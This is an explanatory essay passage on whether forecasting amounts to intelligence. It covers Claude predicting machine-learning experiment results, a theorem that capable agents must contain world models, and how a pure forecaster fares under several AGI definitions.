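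One case shows why Claude did better than simple statistics. A method that looked up similar past experiments predicted that a variant of Muon, a technique for updating a model's parameters, would improve the Nanochat system by 0.018, because most similar changes had helped elsewhere. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made it worse by 0.036. Claude, without any records of past experiments, had predicted that the change would make it worse by 0.035.

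Wang and colleagues then let the model choose which experiments to run over several rounds, 24 in all. Compared with starting with no records, the largest improvement it found was 15.8% greater when it started with records from the same system and 11.6% greater with records from other systems. So better predictions led to better actions. But the model read the records in its prompt and wasn't trained on them, so the result shows that good predictions are valuable but gives little evidence about the effects of training a model to predict.

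Like the gene experiments described earlier, these records show the effects of deliberate changes, and predicting an experiment's result does not affect it. Businesses and governments can rarely get such clean evidence.

The robot model described earlier, which predicted video along with its actions, is some evidence that learning to predict the effects of its actions can help a system act. But it predicted only what a camera would show in the next moments, which is very different from forecasting a war or a merger.

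### Why capable agents must contain a predictive model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) address the converse question in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment, however its developers trained it.

The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability P. The agent can see which state it is in. It receives goals of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. If its failure rate is δ, its chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

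Richens and colleagues show how to work out the environment's probabilities just by watching what the agent chooses. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes opens a door. A researcher offers the agent a choice between two goals, that the door opens at most 30 times in 100 pulls or that it opens more than 30 times. A capable agent will choose the likelier one. By raising or lowering the number 30 until the agent switches, the researcher can estimate how often the lever works. The error in an estimate obtained with their method is at most

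√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a lever that works half the time and an agent with a 10% failure rate, the error in the agent's model of the lever is at most 7.5 percentage points if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and at most 0.75 points if it can handle goals of 10,001 steps. An agent that succeeds at longer plans must therefore contain a more accurate model.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that optimize only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even if the probabilities can't be inferred from its choices, so prediction becomes necessary only when the agent has to plan.

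A small experiment tested the method on agents trained in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to less general agents and to agents that can't observe their whole environment.

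This is good support for the view that AGI requires prediction, at least if AGI has to pursue long-term goals. But an agent could acquire its predictive model while learning to act, so it doesn't follow that developers should train for prediction. A system with a predictive model also isn't necessarily an agent. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate model is enough to work out good actions for any well-defined goal, but someone still has to provide the goal and work out the actions.

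The model in the theorem also covers more than the one a news forecaster learns. It includes the effects of every action in every state, even actions nobody would normally take, while a forecaster trained on news mostly learns what happened after the actions people chose.

### Whether foresight is intelligence

Critics of Musk's claim that prediction is the best measure of intelligence object that it leaves out goals and action. A machine that foresees a flood and does nothing is well informed, they argue, but intelligence also involves choosing among alternatives to get something done. On this view, foresight contributes to intelligence but isn't enough by itself.

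The objection is weaker against Musk's version of the claim, because he called prediction a measure of intelligence, and a measure can leave out most of what it indicates, as a vocabulary test does. Most people would also call an adviser with superb judgement intelligent even if she never acted on her own advice. But an adviser decides what is worth mentioning and thinks of possibilities her client has missed. A system that only returns a probability for each question does neither, which is a better reason to doubt its general intelligence than its lack of any means to act.

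Hutter favours a definition of intelligence that includes action, namely an agent's ability to perform well in a large range of environments. Legg and Hutter turned this into a score, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes as the expected total reward over all computable environments and tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI, which nobody can compute, has the highest possible score by definition. A pure forecaster would reliably earn rewards only in environments that give them for correct forecasts.

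A forecaster's standing under the main definitions of AGI depends on whether it works alone or as part of a larger system:

| Definition | Forecaster alone | Forecaster with software that proposes, plans and acts |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or surpasses people at all cognitive tasks | Only if answering questions about plans and designs counts as planning and designing | Possibly |
| Highly autonomous, and better than people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | No | Possibly, if the software finds good options and carries them out reliably |
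| Can, among other things, assemble a model car (Metaculus) | No | Only if it can also control robotic hands |
| Performs well in a large range of environments (Hutter) | No, except where the task is to forecast | Possibly, and AIXI is the ideal case |

The entries in the last column depend heavily on the added software. If the software is a short program that lists a few options and picks the one with the best forecast, nearly all the system's ability comes from the forecaster, and the system will struggle with long plans and new ideas. If the software includes a language model that can already write code, use tools and propose experiments, the system might come much closer to AGI, but the language model might also do so without the forecaster.
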